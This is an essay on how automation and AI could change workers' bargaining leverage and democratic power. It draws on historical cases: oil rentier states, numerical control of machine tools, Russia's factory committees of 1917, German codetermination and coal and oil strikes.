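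A fall in the labour share would not have to make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates the labour share that would maximise wages in twelve industrialised economies and finds that the actual share is higher in all of them. By its estimates, a technology that lowered the share would raise pay, but it also warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first and then collapse before the last task is automated. Pay is therefore a poor measure of workers' leverage, because they could be earning more than ever just as their employers stop needing them.

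### Who would control the systems

In 2025, the AI Now Institute listed only six leading AI companies, namely Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes this to the industry improving its models largely by making them bigger, which favours companies that already have money and computing power. Carvalho expects governments to reinforce this by funding a few national champions and protecting them from competition for the sake of security.

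He also considers the opposite case, in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run and suppliers have less market power. He thought this had become much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025. If a plant runs an open model on its own computers, no supplier can switch the model off. Large-scale use still requires chips that very few companies make, but chips already installed can't strike as human operators can.

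However, competition among AI suppliers determines only who gains the leverage that workers lose. If AI is cheap, most of that leverage goes to the owners of plants, grids and land, who outnumber the leading AI companies but are far fewer than the people who used to do the work. Carvalho therefore says his fear for democratic institutions does not depend on a few AI companies keeping their lead.

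Countries that buy AI from abroad may be in a weaker position than countries that sold oil. Foreign oil companies came to governments because they wanted the country's oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as bringing the resource, which can hide what they take from the buyer. An oil-rich state could eventually seize the wells, whereas a state that seized a foreign company's data centre would have the machines but perhaps not the next model or replacement chips.

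### Can votes and laws survive without leverage?

Retired people can't strike, yet in most democracies they keep their votes and pensions. This is a serious objection to the idea that people's rights depend on their usefulness. A defender of that idea can reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers, and that those workers expect to grow old. No modern state has yet had to do without its people's labour, so nobody can observe the result directly. States that live on oil revenue come closest, so the evidence about them is especially important.

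The "resource curse" is the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly. Some of its causes have nothing to do with rulers neglecting people they don't need. In "Dutch disease", for example, a mining or oil boom draws workers away from manufacturing. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) describes this as one of several routes to the curse, along with rising exchange rates, corruption and conflict. A poor oil state is therefore weak evidence for the leverage argument, and data on democracy are more direct evidence.

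Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed those data, objecting that earlier studies covered short periods and could not separate the effect of oil from the many other differences between countries. They built datasets reaching back as far as 1800 and tested whether each country became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on resources. They found no such link, and many versions of their analysis suggested that relying on resources made countries more democratic.

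The causation may also be reversed. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a short survey of the research, reports Brunnschweiler and Bulte's finding that conflict and poor institutions lead countries to depend on natural resources.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries democratised at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries democratised at more than twice the rate of countries with at least $100 of oil income per person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500. This difference was hard to see in the longer record because no country reached the $100 threshold before 1918 and only four had reached it by 1949.

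They also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo had read the histories of 53 resource-reliant states. Most of these states had grown more democratic, so Haber and Menaldo judged 45 of them to be blessed or unaffected by their resources. But countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy in the same years, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil did no harm.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced companies to give them better terms, and rulers could use the income to keep taxes low and fund patronage.

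Their reply is convincing for the period since 1980, but it only partly supports the analogy with AI. It concerns whether autocracies become democracies, so it doesn't show that established democracies decay when their income changes. The effect also appeared only once governments collected the rents. AI profits go first to companies, so a state would resemble a rentier only if it came to depend on income from taxing or owning those companies. Until then, the closer parallel may be the decades when foreign firms kept the oil money, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no strong effect on democracy.

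Oil states differ greatly. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

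To explain the comparison they report, Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Even a ruler who does not need his people's work may therefore need them not to rebel. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, because AI-based surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. The question then shifts from who runs the economy to who staffs the security forces, and whether a small group could use AI to seize power without them.

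Norway is the strongest example of institutions protecting a democracy from the effects of resource wealth. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident, and it remains a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. They read this as a warning, because few states are governed as well as Norway. The finding also limits their argument. If a country's initial institutions matter most, the "intelligence curse" is less likely to harm today's stronger democracies than its name implies, and more likely to harm weaker ones.

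### How fast, and against what resistance?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of that change to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. Two of them made a related case in a 2025 essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* project page, which treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. The slow work at Yokkaichi suggests that heavy industry is consistent with this view so far.

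Slow adoption gives people time to secure other protections, such as a law that guarantees them a say, before they lose their leverage. It does not undermine the argument, since the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual. Some of the things that slow AI also protect people. An inspector or a professional body can delay a new system because their consent is still required. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform such bottlenecks, for example to test new drugs faster, but a reform that removes a delay may also remove somebody's veto.

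Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people lose power gradually leave out conflict. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including only feedback that makes matters worse, and as describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to respond to what they believe AI will do, much as a rumour of failure can cause a run on a sound bank. Mass resistance might therefore begin well before AI systems could replace most of a country's workers, while those workers still had the leverage to make it effective. This timing is the best reason to doubt that people will lose power without resisting.

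Turchin thinks the resistance could be violent. AI threatens the jobs of lawyers and other graduates, who have the skills and connections to organise, and he thinks surpluses of educated young people helped cause upheavals from the revolutions of 1848 to the Arab Spring. If he is right, power is less likely to pass smoothly to the owners of AI, but it could still end up concentrated, because revolutions have often replaced one small ruling group with another.

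Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and push back through the state, the market or public opinion. They reply that influence through these channels runs in both directions. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same with far more money. This shows that resistance can fail, but not that it has to, since governments eventually restricted tobacco.

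In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine place more weight on competition between states. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary soldiers, and power spread as armies came to need them. Drago and Laine take this as evidence that, in the long run, institutions tend to follow whatever makes a state competitive. One comparison can't establish a general rule, but it does show that a technology can disperse power as well as concentrate it, depending on how many people it makes necessary.

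The proponents disagree about what governments should do while they still need their citizens. *Position* urges governments to tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to care about people who no longer pay much tax. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on such revenue. A government that taxes AI companies and hands out the proceeds would no longer depend on its citizens for money, so in the bargaining model they would have little to withhold from a state that could cut off almost all their income.

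## What happened when workers and managers took control of the shop floor from each other?

After the Second World War, managers in the United States tried to use automatic machine tools to take decisions away from skilled machinists, and partly succeeded. In Russia in 1917, workers took control of factories from their owners without any new technology, but lost that control to the state within about three years. German law gives workers a share of control through seats on company boards.

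American machinists are a useful test of whether people have leverage when they are hard to replace. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts for other machinery. On a hand-operated tool, the machinist guides the cutter with cranks and levers, judges the cut by sight, sound and touch, and largely decides how long the job takes. The historian David Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979) describes how machinists used this freedom to hold back output, which was known as pacing. They did it to stretch out scarce work, to stop managers from cutting the rate per piece, and sometimes out of hostility. The engineer Frederick Taylor had tried to end pacing by moving the machinists' knowledge into management's handbooks, but it was still routine decades later, when the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s.

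### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A car factory can justify a machine that repeats one operation all day. Machine tools make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic machine tool needs instructions that are easy to change. After the war, engineers could adapt the military's gun controls to read instructions from a tape and move the cutter. The difficulty was getting the instructions onto the tape.

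General Electric (GE), Gisholt and a few smaller firms solved this in 1946 and 1947 with record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machinist could correct mistakes on the spot. When the machine played the tape back, it repeated the movements and made identical parts. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, based *Player Piano* on the idea.

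Numerical control (NC) started from the blueprint instead. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working milling machine three years later. Preparing a tape took four steps:

1. A programmer describes the part mathematically.
2. From this description, the programmer works out the path of the cutting tool, along as many as five axes.
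3. The programmer breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of separate instructions.
4. A numerical code puts the instructions on tape, and the machine's controls turn the code into electrical signals.

A simple curve shows why there were so many instructions. Suppose the controls can move the cutter only in straight lines, and the part has a rounded edge in the shape of a quarter circle with radius r. A straight cut of length c strays from the curve by about c²/8r. If the greatest permitted error is e, the longest permitted cut is therefore:

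c = √(8re)

For a radius of 4 inches and an error of a thousandth of an inch, each cut can be about 0.18 inches long. The quarter circle is about 6.3 inches long, so it takes 36 cuts. An aircraft wing panel that curves in several directions takes far more, and the MIT team soon turned to computers for the calculations.

Noble says record-playback could also work to a thousandth of an inch. The important difference between it and numerical control was where the skill came from. A company could keep a record-playback tape and use it to repeat a part without the machinist, but machine shops constantly took on new parts, and each one needed another recording. With numerical control, the company could get the machine's instructions from an office.

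### Why numerical control won

The Air Force's new high-speed aircraft needed parts with complex shapes that neither hand methods nor record-playback could make. Cutting some of them required moving the tool along four or five axes. According to Noble, the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control (NC) between 1949 and 1959. Industry had shown little interest, and by 1953 only one toolmaker, Giddings & Lewis, had invested its own money. In 1955 the technology's promoters persuaded the Air Force to stockpile NC machines, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them.

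Because the government was paying, toolmakers competed on performance and had little reason to make cheap machines. The Air Force also backed a programming language called APT, which could program five-axis machines but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut smaller firms out of government work, so power shifted between companies as well as within them.

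Noble also collected evidence about what managers wanted. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in GE's history, and the company began its automation project soon afterwards. Potential customers who saw demonstrations of record-playback were unenthusiastic, and one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE consulting engineer who had helped develop both systems told Noble that machinists controlled speeds, the number of cuts and output under record-playback, whereas management controlled them under numerical control. Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators couldn't write the simpler programs themselves. They replied that operators could not set cutting speeds or understand the code. When Noble pointed out that operators already did both, one manager admitted that he and his colleague didn't want operators to write programs.

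These remarks are good evidence that managers valued control, but not that their wish for control decided which technology won. Noble gives other reasons in the 1979 essay. Numerical control could cut shapes that record-playback could not, promised larger savings on templates and fixtures, and came with a subsidy. The publisher's summary of his 1984 book on the same history, *Forces of Production*, makes the stronger claim that companies rejected "equally promising" methods because these left control with skilled workers. By Noble's own earlier account, the methods were not equally promising for complex aircraft parts. His case is much better for the simpler parts that most shops made. Record-playback needed no programmers or computers, and small firms never got the chance to buy it.

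In an interview with the Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble also cited a study of metalworking in which direct labour made up about 10% of production costs but 80% of the engineering effort went into reducing it. This fits his view that managers wanted more than savings, though engineers may also have concentrated on labour because they knew how to reduce it.

### What managers actually got

Numerical control gave managers less than they had hoped. They expected to hire cheaper operators who would load the metal and press a button. But cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch the cut and correct it. A crash could also wreck a very expensive machine. Many firms that had started with unskilled operators soon replaced them with experienced people.

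Operators also found a new way to pace themselves. The machines had dials for adjusting the programmed speed, because good work often required changing it. Noble reports that operators in many shops left the dials at a uniform 70 or 80%. Some managers had the machines programmed to run at 130%, so that a dial set at 77% gave the intended speed. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble producing usable parts. Strikes over pay for NC work were common in the 1960s, and one closed GE's entire plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in the winter of 1965.

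But the power to strike is different from the power to set the pace of work, and numerical control (NC) may have weakened strikes even where machinists kept their skills. Peter Downs, a machinist in St. Louis, argued this in a magazine article (Downs (1981), in *Technology and Productivity*). If programmers walked out, the machines could keep running on stored programs, and months might pass before the company felt any effect. If operators walked out, the company could train people to load and start the machines within days. In the bargaining model, stored programs increase what the owner gets during a strike. But Downs also says the machines needed so much correction that companies trained only very skilled operators to run them, so beginners might not have kept production going for long. Companies could also move the work. Wagner Electric replaced its St. Louis machines with NC machines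 in a "right to work" state, where unions can't require workers to pay dues, and both Wagner and Emerson Electric sent more jobs to small and medium-sized shops, whose workers were generally not unionised.

The larger effect on jobs came after the period Noble studied. Japanese toolmakers developed cheaper, less precise machines in the late 1960s, and in the mid-1970s microprocessors turned numerical control into computer numerical control (CNC). Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, measure how exposed each American metal industry was to this change. They combine the types of tool each industry used in 1958 with how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exporters computerised each type, which keeps American firms' own decisions to automate out of the measure. An extra 10 percentage points of exposure, about the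 gap between aircraft and car manufacturing in 1990, was associated with about 9% more value added per worker and about 11% fewer production workers.

Union members largely escaped the losses. The same increase in exposure was associated with about 15% fewer non-union jobs, but had no measurable relationship with union employment. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unions accepted the machines in return for job protection, as port workers did when cargo handling was mechanised. When General Motors refitted its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees and did not oppose the new equipment. It is also possible, given the data, that unionised firms simply automated more slowly. In either case, the unions protected jobs but did not necessarily keep a say over how the machines worked.

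Workers at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, kept a say in how their machines were programmed. Noble compared the factory with GE's Lynn plant, which had about as many employees and the same types of CNC machine. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. At Kongsberg, operators routinely changed the order of operations or rewrote whole programs, and a programmer then approved the corrected tape. In 1971, the Norwegian metalworkers' union hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems. The union later won the right, by agreement, to take part in decisions about technology, and the Kongsberg workers had a "data shop steward" who examined each system before it arrived. Noble warns that the plant was unusual even for Norway, but it shows that operators could use these machines without giving up programming.

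### Did the machines take away skill?

The journalist James Fallows praised *Forces of Production* as history but was unconvinced by what he took to be its wider implication, that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and reduces their skills. His criticism applies less to Noble's 1979 essay, which describes at length how machinists frustrated their managers' plans. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, describes mostly positive academic reviews and a harsh one by the labour historian David Brody, who thought Noble's dogmatism harmed a thesis that Brody shared.

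B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, objected in a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books that the typical user of numerical control was a small job shop rather than an aircraft manufacturer. Such shops liked it for batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts, too many for economical handwork and too few to justify a special machine. Kuttner said he had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. That machinist now planned the cut as well as making it, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. He estimated that 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops. Fallows replied by citing a 1983 industry survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, though the smallest plants were increasing their share.

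Small shops did not all work as Kuttner described. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited seven with between 10 and 200 employees for its 1984 report *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*. The owners had used numerical control to centralise decisions and to get by with less skilled workers overall. Highly skilled machinists disliked the machines unless they helped program them, while less experienced workers preferred them. OTA thought that operators could do more of the programming and that this might even raise productivity, but it found that beyond a certain point operator programming conflicted with how owners wanted to run their businesses.

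OTA chose those shops because they were advanced users, and spent one day in each. The sociologist Maryellen Kelley used a much broader sample, a national survey of production managers in 21 industries in 1986 and 1987. Her *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) finds that small plants belonging to small firms tended to give blue-collar workers the best chance to take on programming, even after allowing for technology and markets. This supports Kuttner on the general pattern, though many small shops could still have worked like OTA's seven. Kelley's separate study, *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, describes control shared by white-collar and blue-collar workers. Adler's *Automation and skill* (1987) finds a similar trend in research from several countries, with automation generally working best when it added to people's skills.

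Numerical control moved much of the power to direct the work, and some of the operating, from machinists to managers and programmers. Ownership did not change, and the power to stop production weakened more than it moved. Managers gained most in large plants, especially where they kept operators away from the programs, and non-union production workers bore the job losses. Military money and managers' preferences shaped the machine that made the change possible. The change was slow. When Noble wrote, about 30 years after the first experiments, less than 2% of American machine tools used numerical control. By the mid-1980s, computerised controls that operators could program had given some of them back part of the power their predecessors had lost.

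Record-playback also suggests that workers' leverage depends on how often an AI system needs a skilled person to show it something new. Machinists kept leverage because every new part needed another demonstration. A robot model that learns from many recorded demonstrations and then handles parts nobody has shown it would remove that leverage, even though all its skill came from workers. The program that runs the two valves in Yokkaichi is closer to numerical control, since it learned on the engineers' simulator and veteran operators only judged the results.

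### Russia's factory committees

In Russia, workers gained control of the shop floor because the government fell. After the tsar abdicated in March 1917, workers in Petrograd, the capital, elected factory committees and drove out hated foremen and managers, in some cases wheeling them through the gates in a barrow. At several state-owned arms factories, the managers had fled and committees ran production for a time. The city's employers' association recognised the committees within weeks, and the Provisional Government gave them legal standing that spring.

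The committees' slogan was "workers' control", but the Russian word *kontrol* is closer to "inspection" than to "command". A committee typically checked the owner's stocks and accounts, watched for materials leaving the site and demanded a say in hiring and dismissals, while the owner went on running the business. Workers went further as the economy broke down and fuel and raw materials ran short. When owners announced closures, workers often suspected sabotage and tried to keep the plant open themselves.

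The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and made workers' control law within three weeks. Their decree opened company books to the workers' elected representatives, abolished commercial secrecy and made the representatives' decisions binding on owners unless a higher council overruled them. Many owners fled or stopped cooperating. Some committees took over their plants, and others asked the state to do so. In June 1918 the government nationalised large-scale industry, and the owners lost their legal title, the last of the four powers.

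By then the committees were already losing control to the state. In December 1917 the government set up a Supreme Council of the National Economy to direct industry from above. In January 1918 a trade union congress made the committees local branches of the unions, which the Bolsheviks increasingly dominated. A decree in March gave the transport commissar near-dictatorial powers over the railways, which workers' committees had been running. In April Lenin wrote that large-scale industry needed "unquestioning subordination to a single will" and urged Russians to study Taylor's methods. For a while, boards ran nationalised factories, and the workforce elected a third of their members. The party then chose one-man management, in which a single appointed director gives the orders. By the end of 1920 such directors ran more than four-fifths of the large enterprises for which figures survive.

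State and party officials therefore gained most from the owners' defeat, along with many prerevolutionary engineers and managers, whom the government hired back at high salaries because it needed their knowledge. Workers operated the factories throughout, but by 1920 they had little say in directing them, and those who went on strike against the workers' state could lose their rations or their freedom.

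### Why the workers did not keep control

A factory committee could stop work at its own plant, but to keep it running it needed coal from the Donbas, metal from the Urals, trains to carry them and cash to pay wages. Committees competed with one another for these, and some sold off stock or equipment to get through the month. Whoever could allocate fuel and credit across the country could direct individual factories, and the committees never built a national organisation that could allocate them.

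Their leverage was shrinking as well. Petrograd's industry had depended on war orders, which ended as Russia left the First World War, and a strike does little harm to the owner of a factory with no fuel or orders, whether that owner is a capitalist or a state. The city had about 400,000 factory workers at the start of 1917 and well under half that by the summer of 1918. Hungry workers went back to their villages, and many of the most active committee members joined the Red Army or the new administration.

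Historians disagree about how far the party intended this outcome. Maurice Brinton, in *The Bolsheviks and Workers' Control* (1970), argued that the leaders never wanted workers to manage production and deliberately dismantled the committees. S. A. Smith, in *Red Petrograd* (1983), put more weight on the economic collapse. He found that the committees had mainly wanted to keep their factories open, and had themselves called for central planning when they could not do so alone. The dates support part of each account. Lenin demanded obedience to a single will before full-scale civil war broke out in late May 1918, so the war can't have been the original reason. But he made the demand after industry had begun to collapse, when the committees had the least bargaining power.

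In Russia, workers first took some control over how work was directed from the owners, and the state then took over both directing the work and owning the factories. Political collapse and armed force caused these changes, without any new machinery. The committees won their share of control over several months and lost it over about three years. Neither Soviet workers nor the old owners ever regained that control. Removing the owners did not settle who would direct the work, and American machinists had lost control of their work even though the owners stayed in place.

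### Sharing control by law

German codetermination gives workers part of the power to direct a company, but not all of it. A large German company has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the supervisory board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the executives, and takes part in major decisions. Without codetermination, shareholders elect the whole supervisory board. In most companies with more than 500 employees in Germany, workers elect a third of it, and above 2,000 they elect half. Even then, the shareholders' side can insist on choosing the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. Coal and steel companies have a stricter form of equal representation that dates from 1951.

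In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used a change in the law to study the effect of worker directors. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted small ones founded after that date, but existing ones still had to follow the old rule. Firms founded shortly before and shortly after the cut-off should otherwise be similar, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the worker directors. Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors would mislead, because the law applies mainly to larger firms, which differ in many other ways.

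Something else might have changed for all new firms at about the same time. To check for this, they also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same. The estimated effect is then a difference between two differences:

effect = (old stock corporations − new stock corporations) − (old limited companies − new limited companies)

If wages were 3% higher in the older firms of both types, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

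The study found no effect on wages or on rent sharing, which is how much of a company's extra profit reaches its employees as pay. Firms with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50% larger. Many economists had expected owners to invest less, because workers with a say in the company could claim part of the return once the money was spent. Their concern was the hold-up problem again, with workers in the place of the AI supplier. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that they found no evidence of lower revenue or employment.

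The bargaining model helps explain why the study found no effect on wages. A seat on the board doesn't change what the owner can earn during a strike, and worker directors with a third of the votes can't win a dispute over pay. They do get information and a chance to object early, which might make it easier to agree on long-term investment. The study can't show what an equal share of votes would do, because the reform concerned only companies where workers had a third.

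Research on other countries and reforms points to similarly small effects. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the evidence and finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, though there could still be moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. It also examines national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and finds no effect on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer suggest that the effects may be small because existing laws give workers little authority and because countries with such laws already had a good deal of informal consultation. They add that the effects may depend on unions and collective bargaining.

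The evidence on automation is less direct. Firms with worker directors had more capital per worker, so these directors did not stop their companies from investing, but that capital includes buildings as well as machines. Boustan and colleagues note that other researchers link industrial robots to falling employment in the United States, but to no loss or even a gain in Germany and Japan. They say those countries have stronger unions and job protections, so board seats alone cannot be credited with the difference. German works councils, which workers in a plant can elect, are closer to the Kongsberg arrangement. An employer who wants to install technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance needs the council's agreement or a ruling from an arbitration panel. The council can hold up a particular system before it is in use, whereas worker directors mostly vote on budgets and on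 who runs the company.

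## Did workers who could stop the coal supply gain political power?

Workers who could stop the coal supply sometimes won better pay and protective laws, but there is little evidence that this power won them the vote. From the 1880s to the 1920s, coal powered the trains and factories and heated the houses of industrial Europe and North America. Unlike the German worker directors of a later period, miners seldom had a formal say in running their companies, but a long strike could bring a city to a halt.

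The political theorist Timothy Mitchell made the best-known case for coal workers' political importance in *Carbon democracy* (2009), an article he expanded into a book in 2011. He told Columbia News that coal "helped create the possibility of modern democracy" and that oil "helped create its limits". If he is right, a society loses a source of democratic pressure when it needs fewer people to keep its energy flowing. Using AI systems to run a power grid or port with a small crew would take that change further.

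### From the coalface to the ballot box

Before coal, people got their energy from crops, pasture, wood, wind and water, which were spread too widely for any group of workers to cut off. Good coal came from only a few places, such as South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia. Britain depended on coal so heavily that by the 1840s, replacing it with firewood would have taken forests twice the size of the country. Coal moved to the cities by rail and canal and through ports, along what Mitchell calls very narrow channels, with large numbers of workers at the main junctions.

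Miners were also hard to supervise. In the room-and-pillar method, two miners worked a section of the seam and left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. They usually decided for themselves where to cut. In many of their strikes, miners were defending this independence against machinery, longer hours or lower pay.

American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries between 1881 and 1905, and at twice the rate of tobacco workers, who came second. The strike rate in coal mining was less than double the rate for all industries in 1881–86 (134 against 72 per thousand employees) and more than triple in 1894–1900 (215 against 66). Frequent strikes are a sign of militancy, but miners could have been militant without being powerful.

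Mitchell argues that coal workers' power came from strikes spreading from the mines to the railways, docks and ships that handled the same coal. British miners, railwaymen and transport workers formed a "Triple Alliance" to act together. In his 2011 book, Mitchell writes that the coal itself connected these workers more than class culture, ideology or political organisation did. *(Post)Revolutionary Interlinkages* (Eslava, Natarajan and Parfitt, 2013) quotes the passage at length.

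A wave of German coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. In the United States, the killing of striking miners and members of their families at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914 caused a crisis for the Rockefellers, who owned the mines. They hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to find a new way of managing workers. In his 1918 report, King warned that closing the mines and railways would paralyse a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". He later became prime minister and laid the foundations of Canada's welfare state. Mitchell concludes that fear of such stoppages helped push owners and their political allies to accept welfare and universal suffrage, which they expected to weaken the workers' movement.

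King's report is good evidence that an adviser to employers took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that strikers got what they wanted. The Colorado miners lost their strike, and the company still refused to recognise their union.

### Why oil was harder to stop

Oil comes to the surface under its own pressure, so it takes fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal, and an oil-fired engine needs no stokers. Oil is also light enough to ship across oceans cheaply. From the 1920s onwards, producers exported 60 to 80% of it, whereas coal exports settled at about 15% of production. Tankers often left port and received their final destination on the way. If a strike closed one oilfield, the company could send ships to another.

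Mitchell describes the coal network as "dendritic", or tree-shaped, with branches at each end and a single trunk between them. Oil often moved through a network more like a grid, where it could take another path if one was blocked.

Suppose a city burns 100 trainloads of coal a week, all delivered on one railway. A strike on that line cuts off the whole supply. Now suppose the city gets the same amount of energy from oil, a quarter of it through each of four ports, and each port can handle a fifth more than usual. If dockers close one port, the city loses the equivalent of 25 trainloads, but the other three ports can make up 15 of them, leaving a shortage of 10. In the bargaining model, rerouting weakens strikers in the same way as a machine that keeps working without them. But rerouting depends on spare capacity. If the other ports were already full, dockers at one port could still cut off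 a quarter of the city's fuel.

After the Second World War, American planners moved Western Europe towards oil. They sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, and justified this partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners. They also had other motives, since Europe was short of coal in those years and American oil companies wanted customers.

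### The pumping station at K3

Oil also had chokepoints, and the Iraqi Communist Party tried to organise the workers at them. The pipeline from the Kirkuk oilfield split near Haditha, with one branch going to Haifa in Palestine and the other to Tripoli in Lebanon. The party concentrated on the pumping station at the fork, K3, which also supplied the petrol that powered other pumping stations. On the railways, it concentrated on the Schalchiyyah workshops, where a stoppage of ten to fifteen days would have halted every train in Iraq.

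During the uprising of 1948, oil workers shut down the K3 station, and the union posted guards to stop any petrol from leaving. The stoppage lasted two weeks. The company then surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers could not risk a battle, so they set out to walk the 250 kilometres to Baghdad, gaining supporters along the way. Three days later they entered Fallujah, where the police were waiting. The authorities sent the workers back to K3 and imprisoned the leaders.

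Mitchell gives other examples of companies and governments limiting the power of oil workers. When Palestinian Arabs struck at the port, railway and refinery in Haifa in 1936, the British kept all three running by having naval engineers work on the railway and Jewish workers replace the other strikers. A decade later, American companies changed the planned route of their Saudi pipeline to avoid Palestine. In 1956, the oil company Aramco identified the leaders of a general strike in Saudi Arabia to the state's security forces, which imprisoned or deported them.

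The geographer Labban points out in *Book Review* that these stories are hard for the theory to explain. The strikers at K3 found and closed a chokepoint but lost because the other side had armoured cars. Labban asks which property of oil explains that defeat and finds no answer in the book. He also asks how governments could have power over a network that supposedly gave workers none, since Arab states used oil cuts as a weapon in 1973. And he objects that the book ignores the Mexican oil strikes of the 1930s, which ended with the industry's nationalisation in 1938.

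Coal strikers who faced enough force also lost. In West Virginia, miners of different ethnic groups staged strikes and then an armed revolt between 1919 and 1921. Fagge's *Citizens of This Great Republic* calls this conflict a "civil war". It ended when federal troops arrived, and the union lost most of its members in the south of the state. But oil workers could succeed even under a dictatorship. In late 1978, strikers in Iran cut the country's oil production by more than half and helped to bring down the shah. They lost this power within a few years, when the new Islamic government suppressed their councils, much as the Bolsheviks had absorbed Petrograd's factory committees.

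Whether strikers gained power may depend more on where the fuel was used than on which fuel it was. Mitchell notes that coal-heavers went on strike in 1882 at Port Said in Egypt, the world's largest coaling station, but that such strikes could not paralyse a local economy that hardly used coal. K3 was similar. Its oil was bound for the Mediterranean, so the stoppage hurt a foreign company and customers who had other suppliers, while most Iraqi homes and workshops kept running.

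### The same mines, with different results

Britain's miners produced the same fuel and held much the same position in the supply network for most of the twentieth century, yet their strikes had very different results.

In April 1921 the railwaymen and transport workers refused at the last moment to support the miners, who fought on alone and lost. Five years later other unions joined them in the General Strike of 1926. But the government had subsidized the mining industry for nine months before the strike and used the time to build up stocks and recruit volunteers. The other unions gave up after nine days. The miners held out for months before returning to work for longer hours and lower pay.

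British miners won a large pay rise in 1972 after a seven-week strike in which pickets stopped coal and coke from reaching users, causing power cuts across the country. When the miners took action again in the winter of 1973–74, the prime minister, Edward Heath, put industry on a three-day week, called an election over who governed the country, and lost office. The next Conservative government prepared more carefully, stockpiling coal at the power stations before the strike of 1984–85. During that strike, the stations burned far more oil. Most miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, and the strike collapsed after a year.

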